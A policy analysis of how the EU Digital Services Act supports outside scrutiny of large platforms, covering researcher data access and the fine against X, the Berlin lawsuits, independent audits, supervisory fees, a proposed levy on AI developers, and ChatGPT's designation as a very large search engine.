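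Applicants need to meet only four of the seven conditions for vetted researchers: those on commercial independence, funding, data security and necessity. They must also use the data solely for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. They don't have to belong to a research organisation, and the article expressly includes people at non-profit bodies. According to Marsh and Seiling's *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026), the Commission has since confirmed that unaffiliated researchers and those outside the EU can qualify.

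### The company as gatekeeper

Researchers apply directly to the platform, because Article 40(12) places the duty to provide access on the company and gives coordinators no part in approving applications. This makes some sense, since public posts are less sensitive than private viewing histories, and checking every request for public posts would soon leave a regulator with a backlog.

The drawback is that a company decides who may study it. A team that suspects X of spreading election disinformation has to ask X for the evidence, and X has an obvious reason to find fault with the application. A Digital Services Coordinator may be slow or overcautious, but it has no stake in what the research finds. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement as a form of "independence by permission", a phrase it takes from the independent observer of Meta's 2020 election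 research.

A platform's refusal is also harder to contest than a coordinator's, which a researcher can challenge under administrative law. In early 2026, Marsh and Seiling, who work on data access at AlgorithmWatch and a German research project, still found it unclear how a researcher should challenge a platform.

### Forms, delays and refusals

Mimizuka and colleagues collected 180 survey responses through professional associations and research networks, then interviewed 19 researchers between October 2024 and February 2025. Fourteen of the interviewees worked at universities and 12 were based in the EU. Most of the applications that respondents described were still pending:

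| Platform or tool | Applications | Accepted | Refused | No decision reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 31 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| TikTok | 21 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta Content Library (Facebook and Instagram) | 19 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| YouTube | 11 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and people who had a bad experience may have been more likely to respond. The survey results also miss some researchers who gained access between the survey and their interview. Still, companies did grant some researchers access to public data, while no coordinator is known to have granted access to non-public data.

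The interviews show more clearly what went wrong. LinkedIn asked one applicant from a civil society organisation around 40 questions, and he thought almost no organisation could meet all of LinkedIn's privacy and security criteria. Meta at first required approval from a university ethics board, which is uncommon for social science in much of Europe. It later dropped this requirement, but applicants still had to sign a legal agreement. Lawyers for Meta and one American laboratory's university took several weeks, perhaps months, to agree on it.

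X told one applicant that her study of hate speech was outside the scope of the DSA, although the law's risk categories include illegal content and fundamental rights. TikTok rejected a civil society researcher and another at a publicly funded institute because neither worked at a university. Article 40(12) does not require a university affiliation, so TikTok's two refusals look wrong.

Companies also expect a separate application for each project. This suits a doctoral student with one question better than a large laboratory, which may have a dozen studies under way and want to react when something new spreads. In September 2026, Bruns noted that platforms' procedures still differed widely and that some companies were slow to answer researchers.

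### What "publicly accessible" covers

An accepted applicant usually gets the data through an API. The company decides what the API contains, and the DSA does not define "publicly accessible". The recitals give reactions, shares and comments on content from public pages, public groups and public figures only as examples.

Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, measured how much difference this makes. They ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election and recorded every post the platforms recommended to those accounts. They then requested the same posts from Meta's and TikTok's research APIs.

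Meta's follower thresholds alone excluded 49% of the posts Instagram had shown. On TikTok, 18% to 23% of posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political content. Some of these posts had already reached millions of views. The APIs also take up to four days to add new content, so they miss Instagram Stories, which disappear after 24 hours.

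The APIs also leave out much of the information attached to a post. TikTok sends 186 data fields about each post to a user's browser, but gives researchers 32. Some of the missing fields are probably technical details that nobody would study. Others are labels for moderation, reduced visibility and AI-generated content, which researchers would need to examine the platform's decisions as well as its users' behaviour.

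Even the data that remains can be unreliable. One of the researchers Mimizuka and colleagues interviewed asked TikTok's API for a politician's videos from one month and received 10, though the politician's profile showed 12. When the researcher repeated the query, he got 9.

Bekavac and Palmieri want "publicly accessible" to cover everything a platform recommends to users, along with all the data it sends to their devices. The main objection is privacy. A teenager with 40 followers may not expect her video to end up in a research database because an algorithm showed it to strangers. But follower thresholds are a crude way to protect her. At the time of the interviews, Meta gave researchers posts from Facebook pages with at least 15,000 followers and personal profiles with at least 25,000, which excludes many politicians in small countries. A threshold based on how many people saw a post would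 work better.

X is poorly placed to object on privacy grounds, because it offered equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reviewed platforms' documentation and other published evidence up to the end of 2024 and rated commercial partners' access as extensive at X, TikTok, Meta and Reddit.

### The dispute over scraping

Researchers can avoid the API by scraping, which means using software to copy what is on a platform's pages. Scraping is also the main way to check an API on a large scale. Bekavac and Palmieri could show what was missing from the API only because they had collected the posts themselves.

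Platforms usually forbid scraping in their terms of service. They have some good reasons, since scrapers can gather personal data on people who never agreed to it, and AI developers scrape posts to train their models. But the same terms apply to a university team studying election fraud. Marsh and Seiling say X has been particularly aggressive in suing researchers, and Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch in 2021. In meetings about the DSA, Pierri and colleagues heard some platforms allude to legal action against researchers and non-profit groups. Signing up for a platform's official API may even increase the legal risk, because a researcher who then also scrapes could be breaking a contract.

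In its decision against X, the Commission found that a contractual ban on independent data collection directly contradicts Article 40(12). Researchers who meet the conditions do not need to ask permission first, because waiting for it could itself cause the "undue delay" that the article prohibits.

A platform may still block a scraper it detects, and the researcher then has to show that they qualify before they can continue. Researchers also remain responsible for handling personal data lawfully. X later committed only to stating in its terms that eligible researchers are not contractually prohibited from scraping. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that the value of this commitment will depend on whether X also avoids using technical measures to block those researchers.

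### The Commission's cases against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, in its first decision that a company had breached the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for X's treatment of researchers. The rest was for its paid blue checkmarks, which could mislead users about who was behind an account, and its inadequate advertising archive.

The reasons for the decision became public in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released it, calling it proof of censorship. They mostly concern poor administration. For the first five months after Article 40(12) took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. Three employees later handled them part-time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply to applicants, but gave them two weeks to answer its own questions. It also asked for more information on one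 point and then refused the application on another.

In May 2024, X accepted 4.7% of researchers' applications for data access. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) presents this as X's general acceptance rate, but it covers only one month. Respondents to the survey by Mimizuka and colleagues had a higher acceptance rate, at nine out of 31. They may have been unusually well qualified or applied at a better time.

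The Commission also rejected X's narrow reading of systemic risk. X had argued that research must be "directly and exclusively" about risks in the EU and about how the platform works rather than how people use it. Under the Commission's reading, a study of election manipulation worldwide can qualify if it helps explain what might happen in Europe.

According to *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers Only If They Last* (Samuel, 2026), X's first proposed remedies were inadequate. The Commission accepted a revised plan in mid-July 2026. X promised free access, faster and better screening, and a change to its terms on scraping (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The European Board for Digital Services had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, and the Commission responded by clarifying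 several points that X must take into account. X has six months to carry out the plan, so researchers may have to wait until mid-January 2027 for changes to a system that should have worked in 2023.

X's companies, its affiliate X.AI Holdings and Elon Musk brought three actions at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026 to have the decision annulled, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. The US government applied on 24 September to intervene on their side. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects that the Commission held Musk and separate American companies responsible for a service they did not provide. If the court does not annul the whole decision, X.AI Holdings asks it to annul the decision only as it applies to that company. A ruling limited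 to who is liable could leave the findings about researchers intact. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

The Commission's other cases on public data have moved more slowly. On 24 October 2025, it announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data, and that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data. Meta's November 2026 pledge covers only the part of its case about reporting and complaints. The findings on research data still appear to be open against both companies more than a year later.

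### The Berlin lawsuits against X

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit that studies elections, sued X for data on posts before the German election of 23 February 2025. It had help from GFF, a German civil rights organisation that specialises in test cases. On 6 February a Berlin regional court ordered X to provide access, but it lifted the order after a hearing in May. The court accepted that DRI could rely on the DSA, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*, but found that DRI had waited too long to claim that the matter was urgent.

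DRI acted more quickly the second time. On 5 November 2025 it asked X for six months of data around Hungary's April 2026 election, to look for coordinated fake accounts and foreign interference. X refused on 12 December, and DRI went to court five days later. A different judge at the regional court ruled on 23 December that the court had no jurisdiction. DRI appealed.

Jurisdiction mattered because companies must normally be sued where they are based, which for X means Ireland. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, who work for DRI and GFF, consider lawsuits there too expensive for most researchers. EU rules make an exception for wrongful acts outside a contract, letting the claimant also sue where the harm occurs.

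On 17 February 2026 the Berlin appeal court applied this exception. It reasoned that X would prevent DRI from identifying risks by withholding the data, and that the harm would occur in Berlin, where DRI planned to do the research. In the translation published by GFF (2026), the court also held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves. It found that civil society organisations can qualify as researchers even if they also have political aims. X had argued that only individuals can qualify and that DRI was an activist organisation.

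The court ordered X to give DRI access until 30 June without limits on volume and to pay the costs of both rounds. X had argued that DRI should have applied sooner because the election date was known. The court accepted that DRI first needed to secure funding, and considered a few weeks' notice enough. This helps researchers who depend on grants.

DRI's victory was limited in several ways. It had already lost the first seven weeks of the period it wanted to study in real time. The court refused to threaten X with fines in advance, because German procedure does not allow this for that kind of order, so DRI would have had to return to court if X did not comply. Writing on 6 March, Alvarado Rincón and colleagues did not mention DRI having received any data. Other German courts can disagree with the ruling, and X can still contest the claim in full proceedings, which might take the question to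 the EU's Court of Justice. After the first order, Holznagel (2025), a judge at the same appeal court, had suggested that it might be better if the law itself let people sue in their home country, as the GDPR does.

### Fines, lawsuits and publicity

The lawsuit was the fastest route. DRI got an enforceable order three and a half months after it applied to X, whereas the Commission took 17 months just to get from preliminary findings to a fine. But the order covered only one organisation and one election, and DRI needed GFF, a commercial law firm and the experience of an earlier defeat to win it.

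The fine has a much wider reach, because X has to change its rules for every eligible researcher. The Commission's interpretation should also help people who apply to other platforms, since companies that charge fees or require a university affiliation now know how the regulator reads the law. The money was probably less important than the duty to submit a plan. No published acceptance rates yet show that X approves more applications.

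Publicity seems to have achieved little by itself. Researchers complained about X for years without much effect, until the Commission used exchanges with more than 20 researchers and other experts as evidence for its decision. Publicity also has risks for researchers. According to Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, the House Judiciary Committee published documents without redacting the names of European disinformation researchers, including people associated with DRI.

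The next test is the independent audit X must submit after carrying out its plan. The auditor might check only that X has a new application form and responds on time. Bekavac and Palmieri propose comparing the data researchers receive with what users see, as they did for Instagram and TikTok. This would take more work, but it would catch a platform that approves every application and then supplies incomplete data.

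## Audits, fees and who pays for scrutiny

X agreed to an extra audit because it had broken the DSA, but Article 37 already requires every very large service to be audited yearly by a firm it chooses and pays. The auditor checks whether the company has met its DSA duties, from complaint forms to risk assessments, and kept any promises it made under the EU's codes of conduct.

### Rules for the auditors

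An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the limits that should reduce this risk. A firm may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. In the 12 months before the audit, it also must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit, though it may still give the same client tax advice.

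The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty. Under the European Commission's audit rules, "positive" means the auditor has reasonable assurance that the company complied. This is a high standard, because the auditor must be confident that the company complied, and finding no sign of a breach is not enough. "Positive with comments" means the same, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about the company's benchmarks. "Negative" means the company did not comply. An auditor without enough evidence can decline to give a conclusion.

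If the overall opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures. The company has one month to respond in an audit implementation report. It can reject a recommendation but must give reasons and explain what it will do instead. The company sends both reports to its coordinator and the Commission, and later publishes them with confidential information removed.

### What the first two rounds found

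Companies published the first 19 audits in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm. Zornetta counted the conclusions for each service, and the results varied enormously:

| Service | Auditor | Complied | Partly complied | Did not comply | No conclusion |
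|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Holistic AI | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | FTI Consulting | 72 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| TikTok | KPMG | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Facebook | EY | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| Booking.com | Deloitte | 33 | 0 | 17 | 30 |

Booking.com and X account for 26 of the 39 findings of non-compliance across all 19 services. Auditors reached no conclusion in 110 cases, about half of them because the Commission was already investigating.

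The second round of audits covered 23 services, and 19 of them received a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one. A few failures are evidently enough for a negative overall opinion, since only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative, while 79% were positive and 15% were positive with comments.

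KPMG, which audits platforms itself, finds a steady improvement because it counts 11% of first-round conclusions as negative. Zornetta's table implies only about 3%, so the two must have classified the conclusions differently. The improvement may be real, but the finding depends on how KPMG counts the conclusions, and auditors may also have become more lenient.

The audits found some of the problems that flaggers complain about. In the second round, 43% of audit reports contained a negative opinion on how platforms tell people what they decided about a notice, the worst result for any duty. Negative opinions on how platforms handle trusted flaggers' notices also increased.

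The reports also describe companies' internal standards. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, notes that Facebook interprets its duty to handle users' complaints in a timely way as a 72-hour limit. Facebook had no equivalent definition for trusted flaggers' notices. A flagger who knows this can ask Facebook to set a time limit for them.

### Do auditors check procedure or harm?

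Critics argue that auditors examine a company's paperwork and pay little attention to what happens to its users. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round audit reports and found that this was largely true of the duties on systemic risk. Auditors checked whether a company had documented its process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. X was the only company to receive a negative conclusion on these duties.

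The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. They did not say whether any feature already launched should have had one. They would have had to decide what counts as a critical impact on risk, which neither the DSA nor the Commission had defined.

Holznagel found that EY was similarly reluctant to interpret the law. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give legal opinions, and the audit relied on Meta's own definitions of unclear terms, so it partly tested whether Meta had followed its own reading of the DSA. For example, very large services must offer a feed that does not use profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting on, but EY did not mention the problem. In its audit of YouTube, EY also declined to give any opinion on the design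 or operation of the algorithms, which are the source of many of the suspected harms.

According to Zornetta, FTI reviewed X's internal processes and concluded that X was giving researchers proper access to public data. The Commission later fined X partly over its treatment of researchers. FTI was the most critical of the first-round auditors, but it missed a failure that counting approved applications would have revealed.

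At other companies, auditors gave no opinion on the most contested duties. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG says auditors should often reach no conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Facebook's first audit therefore contains no conclusion on whether Meta had assessed and reduced its systemic risks, which are the duties at issue in the Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements.

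Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip duties in this way. EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully, so lack of access was not the reason. Auditors understandably fear that the Commission will contradict them, but they can state what evidence they had and still reach a conclusion.

The criticism is therefore mostly right about what auditors check, but it is less clear that payment by the companies is the cause. The Commission's audit rules also focus on how companies assess their risks, and even a publicly paid auditor would struggle to give reasonable assurance that an app does not harm teenagers' mental health. Some auditors have also criticised paying clients. Wikipedia kept its auditor for the second round, and its share of negative conclusions rose from zero to the highest of any service. KPMG may overstate that rise, because it applied the auditor's verdict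 on each article as a whole to every duty in that article.

The company's power to replace its auditor looks like a bigger problem. FTI criticised X for not properly assessing how its recommendation algorithm, advertising and content moderation affected systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might reach different conclusions. It then hired BDO, which belongs to the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating X, and it gave no negative conclusions on individual duties, compared with nine from FTI.

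X may have improved in the meantime, and companies do not always switch to a more cautious firm. AliExpress, the only other service of the original 19 to change auditors, appears to have moved from KPMG to FTI. But any audit firm can see that X changed auditors after FTI criticised it. If the Commission had to approve each change of auditor, companies could still pay for their audits but could not drop a critical firm so easily.

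Auditors could also test outcomes more directly. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines the use of content samples and legal analysis in DSA audits. An auditor could take a random sample of reported posts, ask lawyers which are illegal, and compare their answers with the platform's decisions. This would show whether a well-documented moderation process works, though it would not measure every kind of harm.

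### Four ways to pay outsiders

Most trusted flaggers have no dedicated funding for their DSA work. This keeps many of them independent of platforms, but they cannot hire more staff when reports increase. Hotlines that accept money from platforms can do more, but a platform can withdraw its support, as X did from Point de Contact.

Researchers rely mostly on grants, which usually give companies no say over the results. But grants come in fixed amounts for fixed periods, and research councils rarely decide quickly, so a team that wants to study an election may get its money after the vote. Pierri and colleagues expect research with DSA data to inform official audits, but they point out that nobody has planned funding for it. Researchers may therefore do groundwork for well-paid auditors without being paid for it.

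Of the outsiders who scrutinise companies under the DSA, audit firms have by far the most capacity, because the law guarantees them paying clients. They are also the only ones the company can choose.

Under Article 21 of the DSA, the bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms can charge users no more than a nominal fee. If a platform loses a case, it pays all of the body's fees. If the platform wins, it cannot recover its costs from the user unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. The bodies may not charge platforms more than their own costs, or make their staff's pay depend on who wins.

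Platforms pay for most dispute settlement, but the user chooses which certified body hears the case. A dispute body therefore has little reason to please platforms. It may have a reason to please users, since a reputation for overturning removals could bring in more cases. Because its income grows with its caseload, it can hire staff more easily than a flagger can. But it needs money to get started, and a platform that disputes its invoices or pays late could cause it serious trouble.

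Article 21 shows that a company can pay for oversight without controlling it. An independent authority could likewise assign auditors and bill the company. Flaggers could be funded the same way, although a fee for each notice would reward them for sending too many. A fixed yearly payment would avoid that.

### The supervisory fee

Article 43 of the DSA also requires the European Commission to charge providers of very large services a yearly fee for their supervision. The Commission uses the money for investigations, enforcement, monitoring, designating services and running the DSA's databases. It divides the total according to each service's average monthly users in the EU, but no provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year.

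The Commission charged €45 million for its supervision in 2024 and €58 million for 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Largest online platforms charged EUR58 million for EU digital rules supervision*). Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024 (Brussels Signal, 2025, *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees*). These are small sums for the largest companies, but the cap on fees limits what the Commission can collect from the others. A provider with a net income of €1 billion pays at most €500,000. The Commission can raise €58 million only if the companies that pay have a combined net income of at least €116 billion.

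Storyboard18's *Meta and TikTok win EU legal battle over Digital Services Act fee* reports that the two companies challenged their first fees, arguing that they were paying too much compared with other platforms. The cap makes this complaint plausible, because a service with many users but no profit can pay nothing while a profitable competitor pays millions.

The companies won on a narrower point, the legal form in which the Commission had set out its method for estimating user numbers. On 10 September 2025 the European Union's General Court annulled the individual fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which contained the method. It held that the method, which used data from the market research firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb, was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

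The judges found no error in the duty to pay. They kept the effects of the annulled decisions in place for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly. MLex pointed out that the court had not decided whether it was fair to rely on outside estimates of user numbers. The Commission has appealed, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026), and there appears to have been no ruling by early December. The appeals also give the Commission more time, because the 12 months start only when the cases are over.

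The fee covers only the Commission's costs. National coordinators depend on what their own countries provide. The DSA requires member states to give them sufficient staff, money and technical resources, but sets no minimum.

There is little comparable information on coordinators' resources. MedDMO, a Mediterranean network of fact-checkers and researchers, ran an exploratory survey of 14 coordinators in June and July 2026 for *DSA implementation in practice* (2026). It started from the view that the DSA's daily operation depends on national institutions and resources. European Partnership for Democracy's earlier *From Policy to Practice* (2024) drew on focus groups that included eight representatives of coordinators in six countries. It found that many coordinators relied on informal enforcement because national laws came late. Some of this was a start-up problem, but a coordinator without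 a secure budget will still struggle to supervise flaggers or decide on researchers' applications.

Under the current rules, raising the supervisory fee would help the Commission pursue companies but would not shorten the queue researchers face in Dublin. Lawmakers would have to change Article 43 to let coordinators or outside organisations receive a share of the fee.

### Charging AI developers

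The AI Act has no equivalent of the DSA's supervisory fee. Lawmakers could make AI developers pay for outside scrutiny by copying Article 43 of the DSA, but some of the most important developers might then pay nothing.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion and a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Because of that loss, a fee capped at 0.05% of net income would be zero. A levy of 0.05% on revenue would raise $8.5 million for the quarter. Four such quarters would raise $34 million, about half of what the Commission charged all very large services for its work in 2025.

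Article 43 uses the full-year result, so one quarter only illustrates the problem. Net income also depends heavily on accounting. Most of Anthropic's net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a type of debt that can turn into shares. Its operating loss was $567 million. A fee based on net income could therefore fall to zero because of how a company raised money, even if its models were more widely used and needed more scrutiny.

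**A levy on revenue** would avoid this and would be fairly easy to calculate for a company that sells little except AI. It would be harder for Google, which would have to separate its AI revenue from its advertising revenue and would benefit from making the AI share look small. Revenue is also a poor measure of risk. A developer that gives away a dangerous model might owe nothing, while one that sells a harmless model to many businesses would pay a lot. A minimum fee for every model the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk would fix part of this. At 0.05%, the levy would be tiny compared with developers' other costs, though they could still object to paying it while making losses.

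A pooled fund would collect money from developers and let an independent board decide which auditors, flaggers or researchers receive it. No developer could then choose its own examiner or punish a critical one by withdrawing its money. But if contributions were voluntary, two or three large companies could threaten to leave together. Compulsory contributions would need a new law. Developers and organisations seeking grants would also lobby the board, so its members should have fixed terms and no recent stake in either group.

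**Public grants** would keep company money out and could start sooner. Slovenia's planned call to co-fund trusted flaggers is a small example. But taxpayers would bear a cost that developers create, and a new government could cut the budget. Grants also expose recipients to the accusation that they work for the state, as the German dispute over REspect! showed. An annual call for proposals may also be too slow when developers replace models within months.

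A compulsory revenue levy with a minimum fee, paid into an independent fund, would deal with most of these objections. Public grants could cover the first year or two, until the levy brings in money. The main obstacle is probably political. According to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*, the Commission did not plan a similar charge under its competition rules for large technology companies. If lawmakers create an AI levy, they should put the calculation method in the law itself, so that developers could not challenge it on the grounds that succeeded for Meta and TikTok.

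## ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's rules on fees, audits and data access will cover one AI chatbot, ChatGPT, by January 2027, after it was designated a very large search engine on 31 August 2026.

The designation rests on figures reported by OpenAI. ChatGPT's search function averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous six months (Digital Watch, *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe*). In the six months to 31 March 2026, the average was 159.1 million (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*, 2026). That is more than Microsoft Bing's 119 million but less than half of Google Search's 364 million (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026).

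ChatGPT was far above the DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly EU users by October 2025. In February 2026 the Commission still hoped to finish the designation procedure by the end of March, according to Stieffatre's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*. It took five months longer, probably because the DSA has no category for chatbots.

By early September, the Commission had not published the full decision, so experts could not tell exactly what OpenAI must do (The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*). OpenAI does not appear to have challenged the decision in court. The normal deadline for a challenge, two months and ten days after notification, passed in November, although new cases can take weeks to become public. As of early December, the Commission appears to have issued no guidance on the decision's scope and no formal request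 for information.

### Search and ordinary chat

The DSA defines an online search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results in any format. ChatGPT fits this definition fairly easily when it searches the web and summarises the results. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that it does so for 46% of queries. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued before the decision that the Commission should treat chatbots in general as search engines, so others could follow ChatGPT once enough Europeans search with them.

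The rest of the time, ChatGPT answers from what its model learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this is also a kind of search, because the model has absorbed much of the internet and people use it for the same purpose. This stretches the definition a long way, since the model isn't searching any websites. The European Commission reasoned more cautiously. In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, it called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts "including by searching the web".

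In an example from The Next Web, which draws on reporting by Politico, the DSA's strictest rules should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the same person then discusses with it whom to vote for.

Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat may count as a related system, which would let the Act cover both ordinary chat and search. They do not develop the argument, but it is somewhat persuasive because the same model writes both kinds of answer and ChatGPT automatically determines when to search. The Commission has also said that the designation lets it investigate "any related system".

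Earlier designations suggest that not every other function of an app counts as a related system. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service, and WhatsApp for its Channels feature. If every other function counted, private messages on both services would also come under the risk rules. Article 34 also requires each risk assessment to be specific to the service, and ChatGPT's designation is based on the 159.1 million users of its search function.

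A middle position is easier to defend: OpenAI should have to assess the model, its instructions and the software that decides when to search, even if chat is not a related system, because they all affect the answers people get from ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine make a similar fallback argument, which covers everything from training data to the ranking of sources. But this reasoning is much harder to apply to a teenager who confides in ChatGPT every night without ever causing it to search.

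Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, has named emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design as risks that the strongest duties do not cover. Other parts of the DSA don't cover them either. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, the ban on manipulative interfaces in Article 25 and the special protection for minors in Article 28 apply only to "providers of online platforms". On this wording, Article 28 does not apply to ChatGPT as a search engine, although PPC Land lists it among the advertising rules that matter for the newly designated services.

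### Trusted flaggers and custom GPTs

Article 22, as reproduced by Prighter, also requires only "providers of online platforms" to prioritise trusted flaggers' notices. OpenAI therefore has no such duty for ChatGPT's search results, however many people use them.

Article 35 is a weak substitute for Article 22. It applies to very large search engines and lists cooperation with trusted flaggers among the possible measures against systemic risks. But companies can choose other measures, and OpenAI could argue that this one concerns only platforms because it refers to Article 22. The Commission would have to show that OpenAI's other measures were inadequate before it could insist on anything like a priority channel.

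Flaggers have a better argument about custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users create by writing instructions and uploading files. Users can publish them for any registered user to find. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that public custom GPTs make this part of ChatGPT an online platform, because OpenAI stores users' material and spreads it to the public at their request.

If they are right, OpenAI must already give priority to flaggers' notices about custom GPTs, since Article 22 applies to platforms far below the 45 million threshold. If a fraudster published a custom GPT that posed as a bank's help desk and asked for account details, a consumer group could report it much as it would report a fake Facebook page, because the GPT stays in one place for OpenAI to examine. OpenAI might reply that custom GPTs are only a minor feature of ChatGPT, like the comments section of a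 newspaper. Nobody outside the company seems to know how many people use them.

The Next Web warns that if ChatGPT is treated as a platform, OpenAI might claim protection from liability for text its own model wrote. Platforms already have some protection for what their users post. But the Commission could treat custom GPTs as a platform without accepting OpenAI's claim. Lorente and Gardhouse distinguish between users' instructions and files, which OpenAI hosts, and the model's answers, which it does not host.

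### What researchers and auditors gain

Researchers gain more than trusted flaggers, at least formally. OpenAI has its EU base in Ireland, so researchers' applications for non-public data will join the Irish coordinator's queue.

The right to public data may be less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that it covers whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but most answers are visible to only one person. Users can share a conversation through a link, but according to Lorente and Gardhouse, shared conversations do not appear in a public directory. Public custom GPTs are easier to find.

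A researcher could also argue that an answer is public if anyone can get it by typing the same question. The Commission's decision against X, in which it rejected a contractual ban on scraping, might then protect researchers who send ChatGPT thousands of automated questions. OpenAI could object that an answer does not exist until someone asks for it. Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have ruled on the issue.

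Outsiders will be able to examine ChatGPT's advertising without applying for access. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some European users in August 2026. Under Article 39, it must publish an archive of these advertisements that includes the advertiser, the targeting and the number of people reached. It must keep each entry for a year after the advertisement last ran. Consumer groups could use the archive to look for scams.

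OpenAI must also appoint and pay an auditor. When EY audited Facebook, it relied on Meta's own definitions of unclear terms. Because the scope is uncertain, an auditor that accepted OpenAI's definition of search might never examine ordinary chat. The Commission made its first designations in April 2023, and those services published their first audits in late 2024. At the same pace, ChatGPT's first audit would become public in spring 2028.

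### A request about election sources

Democracy Reporting International tested ChatGPT and two other chatbots from the outside around the 2024 European Parliament elections. Such tests can reveal wrong answers, but not what real voters ask or how often voters get those answers.

Suppose a university team wants to know how ChatGPT selects sources on the French presidential election in spring 2027. The subject fits Article 34, which covers both elections and media pluralism. The team might ask for:

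| Data | What it would show | OpenAI's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly number of election questions, and the share that led to a web search | How often voters got answers without current sources | Answers without a search are outside the designated service |
| Websites that ChatGPT retrieved and those it cited, as totals | Whether it passes over some news outlets | Other companies supply the search results |
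| Share of citations that went to publishers with OpenAI contracts | Whether business deals affect which news people see | The contracts are trade secrets |
| Dated changes to ChatGPT's instructions and filters on elections | Whether OpenAI's decisions changed the choice of sources | Disclosure would help people evade the filters |

The first objection is weak, because deciding whether to search is part of how the search function works. The second is partly valid. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT search relies on outside search providers and partner content, so it may not know why a provider ranked one newspaper above another. But it can disclose which results it received and which of them ChatGPT cited. Strict access conditions could address most concerns about contracts and filters.

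Privacy is a harder problem than the table suggests because, although the team wants only totals, OpenAI would have to search private conversations to find those about the election. It could do this automatically on its own systems and give the researchers nothing that identifies a user. OpenAI might also argue that the totals do not exist yet, as Google could in response to AlgorithmWatch's request about AI Overviews.

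The team would probably miss the election. If it applied in the first week of January, the standard 80 working days would end in late April or early May, around the time of the vote. Its study would then depend on old records, and OpenAI keeps temporary chats for only 30 days, according to Lorente and Gardhouse. The team should ask early which records OpenAI will keep.

### What stays out of reach

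Model weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The DSA's rules do not expressly exclude them from data requests, but a coordinator would have to find that the researchers needed them and that handing them over was proportionate. OpenAI would have very strong security objections, because nobody could undo a leak. The election team would learn more from search records.

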